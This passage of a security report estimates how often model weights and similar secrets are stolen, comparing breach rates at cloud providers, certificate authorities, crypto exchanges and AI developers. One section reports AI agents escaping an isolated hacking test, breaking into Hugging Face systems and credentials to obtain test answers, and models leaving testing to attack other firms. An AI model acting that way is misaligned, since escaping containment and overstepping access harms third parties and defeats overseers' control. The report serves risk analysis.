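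Designs like these resemble an AI company's techniques more than its weights, so an analyst estimating the risk to weights should count insider thefts of designs separately and treat them as weaker evidence than thefts of complete files.

### A rate for large technology firms

A useful breach rate needs a list of firms chosen without regard to whether anyone has stolen from them. One candidate is Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, the four cloud providers whose practices the Cyber Safety Review Board compared, because all four could host weights. The period here is 2006 to 2025, the same 20 years used for the NSA's and CIA's hacking tools, and it begins in the year Amazon opened its main cloud services.

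Only Google and Microsoft have public records detailed enough to count breaches. The Board described how Amazon and Oracle protect customers' keys, but that doesn't show whether either has lost a valuable asset of its own. Recording zero for them would treat missing evidence as a clean record, so the rows for all four providers show results under two assumptions.

| What the analyst counts | Thefts | Custodian-years | Thefts per custodian-year | Chance of at least one theft in ten years |
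|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft: the 2009 theft and the signing key | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 39% |
| The same, plus Ding | 3 | 40 | 0.075 | 53% |
| The same, plus Ding and three intrusions into Microsoft's source code | 6 | 40 | 0.15 | 78% |
| All four, including Ding, if Amazon and Oracle had no thefts (assumed) | 3 | 80 | 0.038 | 31% |
| All four, including Ding, if Amazon and Oracle had one each (assumed) | 5 | 80 | 0.063 | 46% |

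The theft rate varies fourfold depending on what counts as a theft and which companies are included. Chance adds more uncertainty. With three thefts in 40 custodian-years, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.22 thefts per custodian-year.

The rate of 0.05 for thefts by outsiders equals the rate for published thefts of hacking tools from the NSA and CIA, but two thefts on each side are too few to show that companies and agencies protect their secrets equally well. The data are consistent with a true company rate anywhere from about a fourteenth of the agencies' rate to fourteen times that rate.

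Adding RSA, FireEye and Nvidia, with one theft and 20 years each, to Google and Microsoft would give six thefts (including Ding's) in 100 custodian-years, or 0.06 per custodian-year. This rate is an artefact of selection rather than confirmation, because a firm listed for having had a theft adds at least one theft in 20 years, so a list of victims can never produce a rate below 0.05. If the same six thefts had occurred among a hypothetical 20 comparable firms over 20 years each, the rate would be 0.015.

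Microsoft's record probably also looks worse because the Board investigated it so thoroughly, interviewing 20 organisations and getting written answers from Microsoft about its mistakes. No public inquiry of similar depth covers the other three providers, and the Board is unlikely to conduct one soon because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

### Are cloud providers the best private custodians?

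Large cloud providers can spend far more on security than an AI start-up or an outside evaluator. At a White House meeting in 2021, Google pledged $10 billion for cybersecurity over five years and Microsoft pledged $20 billion. But a large budget alone is weak evidence of good security, since Microsoft had one of the largest in the world when it lost track of its signing key.

The hardware that technology companies design themselves is better evidence of their security. Amazon says the Nitro system in its servers gives its staff no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. The consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found nothing to contradict this. Google builds a security chip, Titan, that checks whether a server's basic software is genuine before the server starts. Such designs could reduce the risk from a provider's own employees, which is one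 of the main objections to storing weights in another organization's data center, but few smaller custodians could develop anything similar.

Supporters can also point to how providers respond to failure, and Google's rebuild is the best example. Microsoft began a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and a former member of the review board praises its "significant effort" in Joyce Cyber's *Cyber Safety Review Board*. However, effort is easier to observe than results, and the SVR's hackers got into Microsoft's email the month the programme began.

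The Board's comparison suggests that "cloud provider" is too broad a category. Other providers redesigned their login systems after the 2009 attacks, while Microsoft kept an older design with weaker controls. Amazon derives narrowly limited keys for each customer's requests, and Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so one stolen key would not open every account. The Board recommended only protections that at least one major provider already used. A developer choosing a host would learn more from which of these protections a provider uses than from the industry's average breach rate.

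The most common objection to several developers sharing a provider is that one flaw could expose all their models, much as one key at Microsoft opened mailboxes around the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each hold one model and each has a theft rate of 0.05 a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a given year is about 22 percent. If all five models are held by a single provider with the same rate, the chance falls to about 5 percent, but a theft could take all five. If every theft did, the average number of models lost per year would be the same in both cases.

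Storing the models with one provider is therefore an advantage if the first theft does most of the harm, but only if the provider's breach rate stays low. A provider with five frontier models is a more attractive target than a developer with one, and a state that would not mount an OC5 operation against a single developer might mount one against the provider. The five developers would also have to give up their own copies, or the provider would be a sixth place to steal from.

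A cloud provider also has to accept connections from millions of strangers, and it accumulates old systems that nobody has fully secured. The intruders at Microsoft got in through an acquired company's laptop in 2021 and a forgotten test account in 2023, neither of which was related to the assets they were after. Providers can isolate their most sensitive work from these connections and systems, and Amazon has run isolated data centres for US intelligence agencies since 2014, but this suits only models that the public doesn't use.

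## Certificate authorities and cryptocurrency custodians

Certificate authorities and cryptocurrency exchanges exist largely to guard a small secret, a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities use their keys to confirm the identity of websites, and exchanges use theirs to control customers' coins. Researchers have counted both kinds of institution and listed their failures, so an analyst doesn't have to guess the number of comparable custodians, as they would for hacking tools. In the early years of Bitcoin, an exchange had a breach about once every five years on average. Intruders have taken control of a certificate authority's signing process about once per thousand custodian-years.

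### How authorities protect their keys

A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate, a small file that links the site's name to a public key and carries a certificate authority's signature. The browser accepts the signature only if the authority is on a list called a root store. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly all the browsers and similar programs it studied take their lists from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. It also notes that any one compromised entry on the list is enough to impersonate almost every website. A small authority's key is therefore nearly as useful to a spy as a large one's.

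Unmitigated Risk's blog post *TOFU and the Web* puts the number of approved organisations at about 89, five of which issue 99 percent of certificates. Mozilla defines an operator as an organisation that possesses or controls a certificate and its keys, so each operator counts as one custodian.

A certificate authority's most valuable secret is its root key, which may stay in use for decades. Microsoft accepts root certificates with lives of 8 to 25 years. The authority keeps the root key offline in a hardware security module and uses it mainly to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which sign customers' certificates every day. If someone steals an intermediate key, the authority can revoke its certificate and use the root key to approve a replacement.

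Staff create the root key in a key ceremony, following a written script in a secured room while an auditor watches or a camera records them. They usually divide the cards or passwords that unlock the module among several people so nobody can use the key alone.

Browser makers enforce these practices through their lists. They require regular outside audits, and Microsoft also requires an authority to report a security incident within 24 hours. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, Chrome may remove an authority that breaks the rules from its list. Audits have been a weak point. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, classified 379 failures by authorities from 2001 to January 2019, and 25 concerned audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing. Mozilla's *Improving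 Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced new rules, in force since July 2026, that aim to make authorities' operations easier for outsiders to understand and audit.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that also issued certificates for government services, kept its keys in a hardware security module in a highly secured room. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation, an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the fraudulent certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the intrusion.

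DigiNotar had failed to revoke at least one fraudulent certificate, which covered Google's sites. For weeks someone used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The interception came to light on 28 August 2011, when someone posted the certificate online.

The intruder could issue certificates without copying a key, because the module signed whatever the servers sent it while a key was active, and the intruder controlled all eight servers. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar had almost no records of when. Fox-IT could tell that some keys had been active because the servers had automatically signed lists of cancelled certificates, which requires an active key. The card that unlocked the keys for shop-payment certificates had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have issued certificates with those keys,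 despite controlling their server.

DigiNotar's servers stored their own logs, which the intruder had tampered with. Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates but couldn't rule out others, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, the Dutch state put its own director in charge of operations, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

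### A rate for certificate authorities

Serrano and colleagues studied 379 certificate authority failures, most of which did not involve theft. The most common failure, with 146 cases, was a certificate with incorrectly completed fields. Hackers broke into an authority or one of its agents or resellers in only 11 cases, and poor security controls were to blame in 10 of those.

The study has no category for stolen root keys, and no theft of a trusted root key is publicly known. SSLMate, which sells certificate monitoring, lists none in its *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*, a list of authorities that browser makers have rejected, also includes none.

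Authorities have lost control of signing in other ways. In 2014 India's National Informatics Centre issued fraudulent certificates for Google and Yahoo sites. It blamed a compromise of its issuing process and admitted to four certificates. SSLMate notes that Google knew of others, so the full extent of the breach is unknown. In 2011 the Turkish authority TurkTrust accidentally gave two customers certificates that could sign certificates for any website, and 16 months later someone used one to forge a certificate for Google.

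Multiplying 89 authorities by the eleven years from 2008 to 2018 gives about 980 custodian-years. The table shows the rates for four ways of counting events.

| What the analyst counts | Events | Custodian-years | Events per custodian-year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly known copying of a root key | 0 | 980 | Below 0.003 (95% bound) | Below 3% |
| DigiNotar | 1 | 980 | 0.001 | 1% |
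| DigiNotar and India's National Informatics Centre | 2 | 980 | 0.002 | 2% |
| All 11 hacks, including agents and resellers | 11 | 980 | 0.011 | 11% |

The last row overstates the rate because the numerator includes agents and resellers, but the denominator of 89 authorities does not. The denominator is also rough, since 89 is a recent count that may not fit earlier years. If the average number of authorities were half or double that, the rates would change twofold, whereas the choice of which events to count changes them elevenfold.

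Nine of the 11 hacks happened in 2011. The rate that year was about 0.10 hacks per authority, compared with about 0.002 per year over the other ten years. Serrano and colleagues attribute the drop to stricter requirements, but the rate may also have fallen because one attacker responsible for several of the hacks stopped. In March 2011 someone broke into resellers of the authority Comodo and obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype sites. Fox-IT found the signature from that attack in a script on a DigiNotar server, so the nine cases are probably not independent.

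Any of the 89 authorities could sign for almost any website, so users are exposed to a failure at any one of them. Even at a rate of 0.001 per authority per year, the chance of at least one failure each year is about 9 percent.

### Breaches at cryptocurrency exchanges

Bitcoin holdings are entries in a public ledger called the blockchain. Whoever has the private key for a holding can transfer the coins, and nobody can reverse the transfer. Exchanges, where people buy and sell coins, usually keep the keys for their customers. They can keep them on internet-connected computers (a hot wallet), which allows quick withdrawals, or offline (cold storage), which is safer but slower.

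In *Beware the Middleman*, Moore and Christin examined 40 Bitcoin exchanges that had operated up to January 2013. Nine had been breached and 18 had closed. Quiet exchanges were more likely to close. Busy ones were more likely to be breached, which Moore and Christin expected because a larger exchange has more to steal. In their model, an exchange with a year in business had a 20 percent chance of a breach if it handled 275 bitcoins a day, and a 70 percent chance if it handled 5,570.

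*Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2016) extended the earlier work to cover 80 exchanges through March 2015. Of these, 25 had suffered a breach and 38 had closed. The odds that an exchange would close in a given quarter were about 13 times higher if it had a breach in that quarter. Each doubling of trading volume cut the odds of closing by 12 percent. Breaches had almost no correlation with trading volume in this study, which weakens the earlier evidence that bigger exchanges attract more thieves.

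The second study also found little sign that visible security features helped. The researchers could compare the dates of 20 breaches with the date when the exchange introduced a second login step, and 15 of the breaches came after it. That step protects customers' accounts, though, and does little for the exchange's own keys. Cold storage is more relevant to key theft, but only 31 exchanges said they used it, and the study didn't test whether it reduced breaches.

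The researchers defined a breach as a loss of customers' money through the operators' negligence or misconduct. That includes theft by hackers or operators, seizure by the authorities and accidental loss. At Bitfloor, thieves found backup copies of the private keys and took about 24,000 bitcoins. Bitomat.pl reportedly lost about 17,000 bitcoins because of a badly handled server restart. The study doesn't separate the causes, because outsiders often can't tell whether an exchange was careless or dishonest.

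Neither study gives an annual rate for its whole sample, but both contain enough data to calculate one. Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* covers 822 exchanges, 32 of which had a recorded breach by May 2021. It doesn't give the total time these exchanges operated, so the last row of the table assumes an average of three years for illustration.

| Sample | Breaches | Custodian-years | Breaches per custodian-year | Chance of at least one in a year |
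|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 exchanges, to January 2013 | 9 | 39 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 80 exchanges, to March 2015 | 27 | 137 | 0.20 | 18% |
| The same 80, if every closure without an announced breach hid one | 50 | 137 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 822 exchanges, to May 2021 (three years each assumed) | 32 | 2,470 | 0.013 | 1.3% |

The fifteenfold drop between the second row and the last is too large to accept without question. Exchanges may have become safer, but the researchers also searched for breaches differently. For the 80 exchanges, Moore and colleagues ran 370 searches of a Bitcoin forum, pairing each exchange's name with words such as "theft" and "hack". For the 822, Mukherjee and Moore combined existing lists, which probably omit many breaches at obscure exchanges.

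The number of exchanges is also uncertain. Mukherjee and Moore compared three websites that track exchanges and found that they listed 610, 822 and 1,768, with only 180 on all three. For the same number of breaches, using the longest list as the denominator would give a breach rate less than half that from either of the others.

### Why thefts of coins are quickly visible

A thief profits from a stolen key by moving the coins, and the blockchain records every move in public. The exchange then has fewer coins than it owes its customers, who notice if they can't withdraw them. The record of large thefts is probably close to complete, because it depends less on disclosure laws and companies' honesty than the record of trade secret thefts does. The rate is about 0.20 breaches a year for exchanges and about 0.05 for the agencies and technology companies in earlier sections. Part of that gap may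 reflect thefts that the agencies and technology companies never noticed or disclosed.

An exchange can still hide a loss for a while if it has enough coins left to meet withdrawals. Bitcoin-24.com was breached in October 2012, but the breach became public only in March 2013, so the first study had counted the exchange as safe. Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, had been losing coins for years before it collapsed in February 2014. A thief who copies a key and waits goes undetected until the first transfer. Operators can also steal the coins and close, so the table includes the extreme case in which every exchange that closed without announcing a breach had hidden one.

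### Bybit

According to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, thieves took about $2.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $3.4 billion in 2025. These totals also include thefts from individuals and automated trading services. They are a poor guide to breach rates because a single theft from the exchange Bybit accounts for more than two-fifths of the 2025 figure.

On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit's cold storage. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several of Bybit's staff had to approve each transfer with their own keys through a web page run by another company, Safe. The hackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code to target Bybit. When the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, they signed an instruction that gave the hackers control of the wallet.

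As at DigiNotar, the hackers did not need to copy the keys, because they got the owner's devices to sign for them. Keeping a key in a secure device therefore protects against copying but not against misuse by someone who controls what the device receives. Bybit announced the theft the same day and borrowed enough to continue paying its customers, but it couldn't reverse the transfer.

If a model were locked in a similar device, an intruder could similarly make the device run the model without being able to extract the weights. That would be less serious than theft of the weights, because the custodian could end the misuse by cutting off access.

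### Features that go with low loss rates

Certificate authorities and cryptocurrency exchanges both guard secrets small enough to fit on a sheet of paper, yet the exchanges' early breach rate was roughly 200 times the rate at which intruders took over authorities' signing. Some of that gap comes from how a breach is defined and from thieves' motives, since stolen coins are already money while a forged certificate is useful mainly to someone who can intercept traffic. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a secret's small size isn't enough to protect it.

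Keeping the only usable copies of a key inside a device seems to help prevent theft. The Bitfloor thieves succeeded because backup keys existed as ordinary files, while no intruder is known to have extracted a certificate authority's root key. Frontier weights, however, are too large for such a device, and copies are typically stored on many machines.

Rare use also helps protect keys. A root key is offline most of the time, whereas a hot wallet has to sign withdrawals all day. The DigiNotar intruder could use the company's keys on the compromised network when they were active, but not a key whose card was in the vault. Weights that serve customers are in constant use, so a developer could protect only a reserve copy this way, which would not protect the copies in service.

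Certificate authorities now also have a detection system almost as public as the blockchain, called Certificate Transparency. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that don't appear in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found an unauthorised certificate for google.com in the logs, and the investigation found that the security company Symantec had issued more than 100 test certificates without the site owners' permission. Serrano and colleagues note that logging doesn't prevent a fraudulent certificate and may miss one that an intruder never logs. Model weights have no such public log, so nothing public would reveal that someone was running a stolen copy.

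Certificates also expire, which limits how long a forged one works. In March 2026 the maximum life of a new website certificate fell to 200 days. *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* credits short-lived credentials, visibility and active enforcement with helping the certificate system survive a decade of failures. Stolen weights do not expire, although they lose value as better models appear.

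The last feature is the penalty. An authority that browser makers reject has almost nothing left to sell. Unmitigated Risk lists 14 such rejections between 2011 and 2024, though the list is informal and has at least one wrong date. It labels only DigiNotar's entry a security breach. Most of the others involved improperly issued certificates or broken rules, so browser makers often act on bad practice before anyone has stolen anything.

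That timing may matter more than the severity of the penalty. Exchanges could also go out of business after a breach, and 15 of the 25 breached exchanges in the second study later closed, but their breach rate was still high. Nobody with the power to shut an exchange out of the market inspected its security beforehand, and only 13 of the 80 exchanges said they underwent security audits.

A severe penalty also gives custodians a reason to stay silent. In eight of the 11 hacks that Serrano and colleagues recorded, the certificate authority was not the one that disclosed the incident. DigiNotar kept its intrusion quiet for more than a month while the Google certificate was in use.

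Removal from browsers' lists of trusted authorities works best as a penalty against custodians that customers can easily replace. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but they phased out Symantec's certificates gradually because millions of websites used them. Comodo stayed on the lists, although Serrano and colleagues link it to eight incidents in which someone obtained or could have obtained fraudulent certificates. AI developers have no equivalent of the browser makers, so a developer that lost control of its weights could go on selling access to the same model. A leading developer would also be at least as hard to replace as Symantec was.

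## The security record of AI companies, evaluators and model hosts

Breaches at AI developers don't appear in public ledgers, as stolen coins and forged certificates do, so the developers' security record consists of what they, their intruders and journalists have published. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have come to light since, although several headlines in 2026 called distillation "theft". Distillation copies a model's abilities without taking its weights.

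A small company may have lost its weights earlier. In October 2022 Anlatan, which runs the story and image generator NovelAI, announced that someone had broken into its code repositories, and files that people took to be its image model spread online. A user's post on the website Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces a complaint to Google from that November about the distribution of Anlatan's "leaked checkpoint" files (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). The post is a weak source, but if it is right, this was an asset theft, because anyone with the files could run the model. NovelAI's model was a modified version of a public one and took up only a few gigabytes. The clean record therefore applies to the leading developers, whose files are hundreds of times larger.

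### Leaks from people who had a copy

RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks among leading models. In each case, the leak came from outsiders to whom the developer had given the weights. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access.

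No one has reported a break-in to Meta's or Mistral's own systems. A count by custodian would therefore assign the loss to the researcher or customer who held the weights and leave the developer's record clean, even though the developer lost control of the model.

Such a leak doesn't require unusual carelessness if there are enough recipients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers held LLaMA for that week and each had 0.05 losses a year, the rate of published thefts from the NSA and CIA. Together they would have held it for about 19 custodian-years, and the chance of at least one leak would be about 62 percent.

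But neither Mistral nor Meta was protecting its most valuable secret. Mensch described the leaked model as an old one that Mistral had distributed quite openly, and in July 2023 Meta let anyone download LLaMA's successor. The two leaks are weak evidence about the risk at a single vetted laboratory with one copy, but they are more relevant to a plan that would send weights to dozens of customers or testers.

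Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show which copy got out. Developers can put watermarks into the weights themselves, but according to Bengio and colleagues, making them survive changes to the model is an open problem.

### Other breaches at AI developers

The table lists some of the better-documented breaches at developers of private models since 2023. It leaves out the cases of Microsoft and the Google engineer Linwei Ding, which the section on technology companies covers.

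| Developer | When | Material reached or exposed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology on an internal forum | Intruder |
| xAI | Spring 2025 | Use of at least 60 private models through the company's interface | Employee left an access key in public code |
| Google | June 2025 | Contact details of business customers | Intruder |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | Names and email addresses of some business users | Intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier |
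| Anthropic | March 2026 | 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool | Packaging error |
| Suno, a music generator | Reported July 2026 | Source code and customer data | Intruder |

Google and OpenAI announced their 2025 breaches themselves. OpenAI told its staff about the forum breach in April 2023 but didn't tell the public, and The New York Times reported it fifteen months later. According to the newspaper, the intruder didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, and executives didn't tell the FBI because they thought the intruder was a private individual. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the xAI key. The last two entries come from *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) and *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), both in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic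 Co-operation and Development (OECD). AI software writes the monitor's summaries, so the details deserve some caution.

None of the six is a known theft of weights. The xAI key came closest, but a stranger who found it could only have sent questions to models on xAI's servers until the company cancelled the key. The forum discussions and the source code are more like Ding's files, since they could reveal how a company works but wouldn't give a thief a working frontier model. In a similar case, xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 for allegedly copying trade secrets to his own storage.

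A rough breach rate can be calculated for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which sell access to the best-known private models. The table has four confirmed breaches at these companies, leaving out the xAI key because nobody has shown that a stranger used it. Ding's theft and the Salesloft Drift intrusion at Google bring the total to six. The four companies had about 15 custodian-years from 2023 to November 2026, so the rate is at least 0.4 breaches per company per year, and the list is surely incomplete. That rate corresponds to an annual chance of about 33 percent, close to Cyentia Institute's 32 percent for the largest companies, though the match is partly luck. There was no known theft of weights from the four companies in this period.

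### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that its users upload. Most are public, so copying them reveals no secrets, but customers can also store private models there, so the company also holds weights that their owners want to keep private.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual refusals reduced, and the models had tried to get the answers to the test.

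According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), a commentator's summary of the published accounts, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and were removed on 13 July. In that time they reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, one internal database, some code repositories and some credentials, including one stored secret that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to access its credential stores. The company found no unauthorised changes to any software it had shipped.

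The material that Hugging Face listed does not include private weights. Neither company has reported that the agents reached a customer's private model or copied their own weights out of OpenAI. This is reassuring, but it isn't proof. Hugging Face found no bulk copying from its database on the machines it examined, and as Dubach points out, that doesn't establish that no data left its systems. Hugging Face's first notice also reported no evidence of tampering with public models, which is a separate danger for a host because a changed file would spread to everyone who downloaded it.

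Hugging Face found and removed the intruder in about two and a half days, whereas the CIA took about a year to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. But this intruder was easy to notice because it took about 17,600 actions over the whole campaign, most of which failed (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A patient intelligence service would probably make far fewer attempts, so the quick response is only weak evidence that Hugging Face would catch one.

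The episode reflects worse on OpenAI. It had described the test environment as highly isolated, yet the models got out and worked on the open internet for days. OpenAI wrote that its own security team discovered the activity. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that staff first saw signs of it on the weekend of 18 July, five days after the activity ended and two days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's agents had also escaped weeks earlier by exploiting a flaw in the systems that supported its security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

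A thief stealing weights would also need an unmonitored way out of the developer's network. The comparison is limited, because the agents sent out commands and small files, and several terabytes leaving a network should be easier to spot. The test environment may also have been well separated from any stored weights.

The incident also adds a kind of thief that RAND's five attacker grades don't cover, because they describe teams of people. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) listed three ways dangerous weights could end up outside a company's computers: someone steals them, the company publishes them, or the model copies itself. The last is now harder to dismiss. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covers the incident alongside one in which Anthropic's models left internal testing and broke into other companies. An analyst might treat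 a model as an insider, because it already runs on the custodian's machines with some authorised access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. As Dubach notes, one unusual test with weakened safeguards isn't enough to estimate a breach rate.

### Why distillation is not weight theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can distill a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions through its public interface and training its own model to give similar answers. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were distilling leading US models. The agencies counted six such companies, and the targets were Claude,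 GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In July the US government had accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

Distillation does not copy the owner's weight file. The copying company ends up with different weights, perhaps in a different architecture, that imitate only what the original model's answers revealed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign whose operators manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing protected reasoning, the working that a model does before it answers and that OpenAI withholds from users. According to OpenAI, the operators did not break its encryption or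 compromise a database.

Counting distillation as theft would distort any comparison of custodians. If each of the four developers faced one distillation campaign in 2026, their rate would be one "theft" per custodian-year. A government laboratory running the same models on an isolated network would have a rate of zero, because outsiders can't query its models. The difference would come from selling access, not from how well either side guards its files. Moving a copy of the weights to the laboratory wouldn't reduce distillation if the developer kept serving the public.

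Distillation affects the risk of theft because it gives rivals a cheaper way to get part of what they want. If, hypothetically, a company twelve months behind the leader could close eight of those months by distillation, stealing the weights would gain it only four more. Publicly downloadable models have a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues put the best of them less than a year behind the best private ones. A state may see little reason to mount an OC5 operation for a lead that short, and some of the developers' clean record could reflect this rather than good security.

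Distillation doesn't remove the incentive to steal weights, because it works only on models that a company offers to outsiders, and the leading developers have stronger ones that they haven't released. Stealing weights also becomes more attractive relative to distillation as developers get better at hiding their models' reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. The distillation campaigns show that well-funded rivals want these particular models, so lack of interest is a poor explanation for the absence of known thefts.

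### Developers' promises and outside assessments

Developers began to publish security commitments in 2023. Anthropic's first such policy, quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, promised that models at its third risk level, ASL-3, would be secure enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states "cannot steal them without significant expense". In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had applied this level of protection to a new model, Claude Opus 4, including early limits on the bandwidth of outgoing data. The policy in force at the time did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company.

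A promise to stop crime syndicates and insiders corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3. It gives little assurance against OC4 and OC5 operations, the grades that include the leading states. The phrase "significant expense" is also hard to test. A state that spent $10 million, RAND's upper limit for an OC4 operation, to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions would have incurred a significant expense but paid only a small fraction of the model's cost.

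Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks don't necessarily include security commitments. They found that some developers promise to protect weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Outside assessments are less optimistic than the companies' commitments. RAND concluded in 2024 that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies were on course to make. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. They write that some improvements could come quickly, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years, and that private companies lack classified intelligence about who might attack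 them.

These judgements rest on expert opinion and the general state of technology, and no outside body appears to have published a test of how a named developer stores its weights. A company's own description is a poor substitute for such a test, as OpenAI's "highly isolated" test environment showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors models and includes a part on how it responds to and discloses incidents. A fixed disclosure policy would help anyone estimating breach rates if it also covers thefts of the company's own secrets, not only harm to other people.

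### What is known about evaluators

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights from an outside evaluator, but there is no public list of evaluators that hold weights, so the custodian-years could be close to zero. According to Dubach, OpenAI has acknowledged incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and Irregular, a security company, and has said the incidents were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. No public account connects either of them with a loss of weights.

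If two evaluators had each held a frontier model for a year without a theft, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.5 thefts per custodian-year, or an annual chance of up to 78 percent. Because that bound rules out almost nothing, an evaluator's size, its staff's access and the form in which it receives the model are better evidence of its theft risk than its history.

A thief seeking a developer's weights might also start with an evaluator, even if the developer has refused to give it the weights. OpenAI brought in the evaluators METR and Redwood Research to assess what its models did in July. Such work can give an evaluator detailed knowledge of a developer's systems and their weaknesses. That knowledge could help a thief, much as FireEye's files would have been useful to anyone planning to attack its clients.

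### How much the clean record is worth

The four developers named in the distillation warning make a reasonable list for the zero-event bound, because US agencies chose them based on how much rivals wanted their models, not on their security. If we count from when each company first announced or sold access to a large private model, then by the end of November 2026 OpenAI has about 6.5 years (from GPT-3 in June 2020), Google 4.7 (PaLM, April 2022), Anthropic 3.7 (Claude, March 2023) and xAI 3.1 (Grok, November 2023). The total is 18 custodian-years with no known theft.

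The second row of the table adds Microsoft, which has hosted OpenAI's models throughout, and Amazon, which became Anthropic's main cloud provider in September 2023. The third row covers the twelve companies with safety frameworks, with the illustrative assumption that each held valuable private weights for three years. Some of these companies publish their weights, so the true total is probably lower.

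| Custodians counted | Custodian-years | 95% upper bound on the rate | Highest annual chance per custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | 18 | 0.17 | 15% |
| The same, plus Microsoft and Amazon as hosts | 28 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Twelve companies with frameworks, three years each (assumed) | 36 | 0.08 | 8% |

The record is consistent with a higher risk for the group than the bound for any one custodian. If all four developers had a rate of 0.17 thefts per year, the chance that at least one of them lost its weights in a given year would be about 49 percent. An average estimate of the rate is much lower, at about 0.03 thefts per custodian-year using the Jeffreys prior and 18 custodian-years with no recorded theft, but much of that figure comes from the prior.

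If AI developers had the early cryptocurrency exchanges' breach rate of 0.20 a year, the chance of their record of 18 clean custodian-years would be only about 3 percent. At 0.05, the rate for published thefts from the NSA and CIA and for outside thefts from Google and Microsoft, it would be about 41 percent. The developers' record therefore does not show that they protect their weights better than those institutions protected their own secrets. Ruling out a rate of 0.05 would take about 60 clean custodian-years, which the four companies would not reach until 2037.

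## Correcting for hidden thefts and unequal attackers

The rates in earlier sections count only thefts that somebody noticed and somebody made public. They also lump together custodians that capable attackers try constantly and custodians that such attackers mostly ignore. An analyst can separate these effects by splitting the recorded rate into four factors:

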